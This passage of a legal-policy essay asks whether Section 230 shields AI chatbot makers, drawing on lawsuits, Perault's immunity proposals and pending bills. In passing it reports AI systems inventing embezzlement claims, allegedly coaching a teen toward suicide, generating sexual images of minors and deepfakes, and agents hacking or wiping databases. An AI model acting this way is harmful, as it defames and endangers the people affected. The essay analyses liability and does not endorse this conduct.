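*Walters v. OpenAI* is the real case most like Keller's. A journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, had embezzled money, but did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, a decision without a trial, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

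OpenAI won without relying on Section 230. Early in the case, OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the claims were false and that ChatGPT's terms of use warned about hallucinations, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reported that Cason found neither negligence nor actual malice, the knowing or reckless falsehood that public figures must prove. A private person like Keller can often win by proving negligence alone, but Walters would have lost under that standard too.

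In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbots, died by suicide. She based much of the case on product liability, arguing that the company had designed a dangerous product. In May 2025, the judge let most of her claims go forward. Character.AI had raised a First Amendment defense but had not invoked Section 230. One person who spoke to Fortune in October 2025 took this as "kind of a recognition" that the immunity probably does not work for chatbots. That is plausible, but the company may instead have thought another defense was stronger or wanted to avoid an unfavorable precedent.

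A product claim shifts attention to the second of the three questions that Perault says judges ask, which is whether the claim treats the company as a publisher. If a plaintiff says that a company released a chatbot without adequate safeguards for children, the court may decide that the claim does not, so it never has to decide who created the chatbot's words. The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees this pattern across the first wave of cases and describes it as a change in the claims people bring, not a narrowing of Section 230. Such rulings are bad for AI companies but give Perault's third premise little support.

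The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, accuse OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that coached him to do it. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also listed Section 230 among its defenses. Defendants usually list every defense they might want later because they can lose the ones they omit, so this is weak evidence of how much OpenAI trusts the argument.

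Seeborg may eventually face the question. He is handling a suit that alleges ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. In April, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported a ruling in that suit on whether to wait for related cases in state court. An appeals ruling could take much longer, partly because the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2026 that it could not hear Meta's immediate appeals of rulings that denied the company Section 230 immunity (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, opinion by Judge Nguyen).

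### Grok's images

The lawsuits over Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's xAI, could produce a clearer answer. In January 2026, sexually explicit images of minors that Grok had generated on the social network X caused an outcry. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, wrote that courts had yet to decide whether a generative model creates such content or merely hosts it. Swift doubted that this controversy would necessarily force a decision.

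A group of women has since brought a proposed class action against xAI, the maker of Grok, over sexual deepfakes of them. In a procedural ruling, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). xAI has also challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. In September 2026, a judge declined to block the law temporarily because xAI had not shown that it would suffer immediate, irreparable harm. The judge left the First Amendment question open (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

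If xAI invokes Section 230, its best argument will be that users choose the victim and ask for the image. But the photograph a user uploads may be innocent, and the unlawful part is the sexual image Grok generates from it. Under Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*, that image would be xAI's creation even though the user's request inspired it. xAI's position is therefore weaker than that of a company whose chatbot only improves the wording of a user's libel.

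Grok also replies to people on X who ask it whether viral posts are true. Villanueva (2026) points out in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that Section 230 is harder to apply when X both spreads a fake and offers Grok to verify it. On Perault's reading, X would normally be immune from liability for a fake video that a user posted, but the immunity would not cover Grok's false assurance that the video is real.

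### A German comparison

Under German law, a court in Munich treated an AI-generated summary as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction against repeating its false claims, Techdirt reported in July 2026. Two local publishers had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. For some searches, these falsely linked the publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the AI had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and had made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

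*O'Kroley* left open what happens when Google's own software makes the false connection. The Munich court considered that question, and its reasoning is close to Perault's distinction between pointing to existing pages and writing something new. But the court did not have to interpret Section 230 or decide what it means to develop content "in part", and its order does not bind American courts. The publishers wanted Google to stop making the claims, whereas Walters sought damages and lost because he could not prove fault.

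## The cost of liability and the options for Congress

Perault expected AI companies to have no immunity and thought they needed some. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, agreed in a 2023 reply to Perault that Section 230 does not cover LLMs, but argued that Congress should leave it that way.

### What liability would do to chatbots

Perault grants that if companies are liable for harmful text, their engineers will work harder to prevent it. His examples include bomb-making instructions, racist language and help for students who cheat. Losing immunity would do little to prevent some of these, since no general law lets anyone sue because a chatbot wrote a student's essay. This benefit is clearest for harms like Keller's, which the law already recognizes.

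Perault worries more about the drawbacks of liability. If any user's prompt could lead to a lawsuit against a company, he expects the company to leave LLMs out of some products, restrict what they can do in others, or admit only users it has vetted. Because state laws differ, it might have to alter its product from state to state or withdraw from some states. To be safe, it would block lawful speech as well as unlawful speech. Fewer small companies would enter the market, because they can't afford lawyers as easily as Google and Microsoft can.

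The worry about state laws seems the weakest of these. Newspapers and film studios have no Section 230 immunity for their own words, yet they sell the same product nationwide under fifty states' libel laws. The worry about speech is stronger. A company that feared libel suits could make its chatbot refuse every question about whether a named person committed a crime. That would protect Keller but also hide accurate reporting about a treasurer who did steal. The company could owe damages for a false accusation and gains little from a true one, so it has a reason to refuse too often.

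Replying to the point about small companies, Bergmayer wrote that a national restaurant chain can probably defend a food poisoning suit more easily than a small restaurant can, but that nobody should respond "by making it easier for small businesses to poison people." This is a good reply when the plaintiff has a sound claim, but less so when the claim is weak, because a small company that did nothing wrong still has to pay its lawyers. The comparison also doesn't address speech, since nobody loses access to information when a restaurant stops serving a dish.

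Bergmayer mainly argued that the United States had no comprehensive AI regulation, which left tort law as "one of the only checks" on reckless products. With immunity, companies would keep the profits from a barely tested technology while everyone else bore the harm. He therefore welcomed the narrower deployment that Perault feared. But he was willing to reconsider immunity if the benefits of LLMs became apparent and frivolous lawsuits seemed to be holding them back. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT was mostly "a fun toy", which is no longer a fair description of such systems, so his first condition is met. The second is harder to establish, because the prominent lawsuits so far concern suicides, sexual deepfakes and stock fraud, subjects that few people would call frivolous.

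### Why defendants want to win early

Even a company that expects to win a lawsuit would rather win it at the start, before both sides demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which is often very expensive. OpenAI won *Walters* without Section 230, but only at summary judgment, which usually comes after that stage. The judges in *Roommates.com* worried that without strong immunity, websites would "face death by ten thousand duck-bites". In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it allows early dismissal, without which many websites would remove lawful posts to avoid being sued.

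Masnick was attacking the Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to protect adolescents. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others go ahead, and Meta appealed immediately. Ordinarily a party must wait for the final judgment and appeal everything at once. Courts make an exception for a few rights that a trial would destroy, such as a government official's immunity from suit.

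On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not entitle defendants to appeal before trial, because it provides only "a defense to liability". An appeals court can correct a wrongly rejected defense after the trial, but it would be too late to protect a right not to stand trial. The court acknowledged that it had sometimes called Section 230 "immunity from suit", but said it had never decided the point. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western and plains states, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

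Trial judges can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the outset. But if the judge refuses, the defendant must now go through the whole lawsuit before appealing, unless the judge permits an earlier appeal. Meta asked for that permission on one group of claims, and the judge refused. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) points out that smaller services, unlike Meta, can't afford a full lawsuit. But EPIC, a privacy group, explains that a party who could appeal each decision separately could drag out a case indefinitely and make it more expensive. A plaintiff like Keller would probably run out of money before an AI company did.

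Under the ruling, if Congress copied Section 230's wording into a new immunity for LLMs, a startup that lost its motion to dismiss would probably have to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Congress can avoid this by explicitly granting immunity from suit. The Ninth Circuit cited a public health statute that makes people "immune from suit and liability", and an antitrust provision that expressly spares defendants the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". Perault wanted to spare small companies those burdens, but his 2023 proposal doesn't say whether the immunity should be from suit or only from liability.

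### Perault's options

The smallest change Perault considers is to delete "in part" from the definition of an information content provider, so that it covers only someone responsible "in whole" for the information. He thinks this would protect companies when their LLMs generate illegal content in response to a prompt. He objects that it would also give every other platform broader protection, which most lawmakers don't want. Under the changed definition, he thinks Roommates.com might have kept its immunity even for the discriminatory questions, because its subscribers chose the answers.

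Alternatively, Congress could keep the definition of an information content provider but exempt LLMs from it when they answer a query from a user who meets that definition. This would leave the law unchanged for the rest of the internet. Perault considers the exemption too broad for LLMs because he thinks the law should give their makers a reason to avoid illegal output.

Both edits have a drafting problem that Perault doesn't discuss. Section 230 would still require *another* content provider, and exempting the model doesn't make a user who asked who Ruth Keller is the author of an accusation that the model invented. Deleting "in part" causes a different problem when the user and the model each contribute some of a libel. Neither is responsible for the whole, so the text has no content provider. The exemption also mentions only the model, although Keller would sue the company. Judges might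 overlook these gaps because they could see what Congress intended, but companies would have to litigate the question first, and Perault wants to spare them that expense.

Perault suggests that either edit might attract more votes as part of a bargain. Democrats might accept protection for LLMs if the same bill stopped platforms from using Section 230 against state civil rights claims. Republicans might accept it in exchange for more liability when platforms remove conservative speech. He warns that experts say such additions are likely to increase censorship in some cases and spread harmful content in others.

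Perault prefers a new law that would leave Section 230 unchanged. It would give LLM companies a narrow immunity that could expire after two years, with exceptions for cases such as active involvement in federal crimes. Companies could share data with researchers, and the law would protect both if they followed good privacy and security practices. Government-funded audit committees of technologists, academics and community organizations would study the effects of LLMs, including whether they disproportionately harmed marginalized groups or censored particular political views. The law might require the committees to recommend permanent rules to Congress at the end.

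If Congress had passed this law in spring 2023, lawmakers could have learned a good deal by 2025. Researchers with access to company data might have measured how often chatbots generate criminal accusations against real people, and whether leading questions make that more likely. Court cases can't provide these figures because they involve only people who sue. But lawmakers would have learned much less about the cost of liability, because the law would have suspended liability during the research, so nobody could have observed which features companies drop when they fear lawsuits. The committees would also have spent much of their time on models that were out of date before their final report.

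People harmed during the two-year experiment would have borne the losses. Perault doesn't propose a compensation fund or say whether victims could sue once the immunity expired. If they couldn't, Keller would have no claim against the company over a false accusation generated by its model, and, as Volokh pointed out, she might have nobody else to sue. The immunity would have made little difference to Mark Walters, who lost anyway. It could have mattered far more in *Garcia*, where the boy died in 2024, though a narrow immunity might not have covered a claim about a product's design. A law that paid victims from a public or industry fund while protecting companies would have answered much of this objection.

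Miers offers a way to narrow the immunity by conduct instead of by time. In 2023 she worried that independent developers were "likely unequipped to deal with an inundation of litigation" (Bailey, 2023, *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish*). She has since changed her mind about Section 230 but is still reluctant to hold a company liable when users deliberately get around reasonable safeguards. An immunity limited to that situation would let Keller sue over the answer to an innocent question, but would protect the company from someone who had tricked the model into writing the libel. But whether safeguards were reasonable depends on evidence, so a judge often could not decide it on a motion to dismiss. The rule would therefore save small companies less money than Perault's, though it would be fairer to victims.

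### What Congress did instead

Perault doubted that any of his options was politically feasible. He expected hearings about whatever had attracted bad publicity, and bills written more to win headlines than to become law.

Four months after Perault's essay appeared, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity. Their bill, as quoted by Bailey, would have removed it in civil claims and criminal prosecutions "involving the use or provision of generative AI". Bailey inferred from the bill that the senators must have believed Section 230 already protected chatbots, but that doesn't follow, because legislators often write bills to remove doubt. The word "use" was a more serious problem, because a social network that moderates posts with generative AI might have lost its immunity for the posts themselves. Miers sees this danger in blanket rules.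 The bill did not become law.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier defended it partly with Perault's argument that a patchwork of liability rules would hurt small developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that the moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with "a regulatory vacuum". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

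Two bills from the same year dealt with liability directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, if the developers publish technical information about them. Like Perault's plan, it offers protection in exchange for disclosure, but it would not help a company whose chatbot produces libel in a conversation with an ordinary user. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let people sue over AI systems as defective products.

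Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In March, the White House had sent Congress a four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The blogger treeofwoe (2026), in *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, read it as an attempt to turn the administration's AI policy into legislation that a later president could not simply revoke. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Libel law doesn't target AI, so a ban with that wording probably wouldn't affect Keller's suit. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill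 would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies.

Other lawmakers wanted more liability. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in the fall that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that a House Democrat also circulated a draft to make it easier for people to sue AI developers.

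Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not careless, was also gaining support. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that it might not work and could discourage open-source development. Strict liability would also help libel victims less than it would help people hurt by an agent's hacking, because the Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern.

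As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. Most of them address a different problem from Perault's. A hacking victim isn't complaining about published text, so a rule about agents could become law without settling who develops a chatbot's answers.

### What Perault says now

As head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, Perault has kept much of his 2023 argument. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), he called for a national strategy and objected to a "state-by-state patchwork". In *The Evidence Gap* (2026), Ramaswamy and Perault argue that judges who must weigh a state law's benefits against its burden on interstate commerce almost never have the data to do it well. Perault had similarly urged researchers to measure the costs of liability.

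The firm's own proposals go further than Perault's two-year plan. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a16z recommends a presumption that users, not developers, are liable for outputs they prompt. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for example by intentionally designing a product to do wrong. The firm also suggests capping damages, setting a deadline for claims that runs from a product's release, dismissing weak cases faster, and making each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. Only its proposed regulatory sandboxes would be temporary, like Perault's immunity. They would relieve some developers of particular liability rules while the government collects evidence.

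The presumption makes sense for someone who sets out to misuse a chatbot, or who relies on its answer without checking. Bailey describes two New York lawyers who filed a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge held the lawyers responsible. The presumption makes much less sense for a user who asks who Ruth Keller is. Keller might struggle to overcome it because the company didn't intend the accusation, and she might still have no good claim against the user, who did nothing wrong. The firm insists that people who suffer harm should have recourse, but it would need a clearer exception for hallucinations to give Keller any.

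Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) does not ask for complete immunity. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, says that AI should not serve as a liability shield and that states should keep their power to decide tort claims. The firm has a financial interest in how Congress assigns liability. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical survey of the firm's investments, reports that the firm is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and helped launch a $100 million political fund.

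### Wide deployment without a settled rule

Companies held back less than Perault feared. Google put AI-written summaries above its search results, X let Grok answer its users in public, and Meta gave advertisers a tool that writes their copy. Startups kept entering the market, some with risky products. Johnston's survey of Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio includes companion apps that Johnston links to suicide and a platform hosting thousands of models for making deepfakes.

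The wide deployment of generative AI doesn't show that Perault was wrong about the costs. He was predicting what companies would do if they clearly faced liability, and no appeals court has ruled that they do. Some may have expected to win on Section 230. Others may have judged that libel suits are hard for plaintiffs to win anyway, or that falling behind a competitor would cost more than a few settlements. Nobody can count the features that cautious lawyers stopped or the startups that never opened. For the same reasons, wide deployment doesn't show that companies can easily bear liability, and the harms that followed don't show that the threat of liability fails to make products safer.

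Insurance may provide better evidence. Parekh (2026), in *AI: No Section 230 for AI*, wrote in October that insurers were pulling back from AI and that the available policies covered only $9 million to $50 million each. If insurance stays scarce, it will hurt startups before it hurts Google, much as Perault predicted. But insurers also worry about what AI agents do, and Section 230 would not protect a company whose agent wiped a customer's database. So their caution reflects much more than the cost of lawsuits over what chatbots say.
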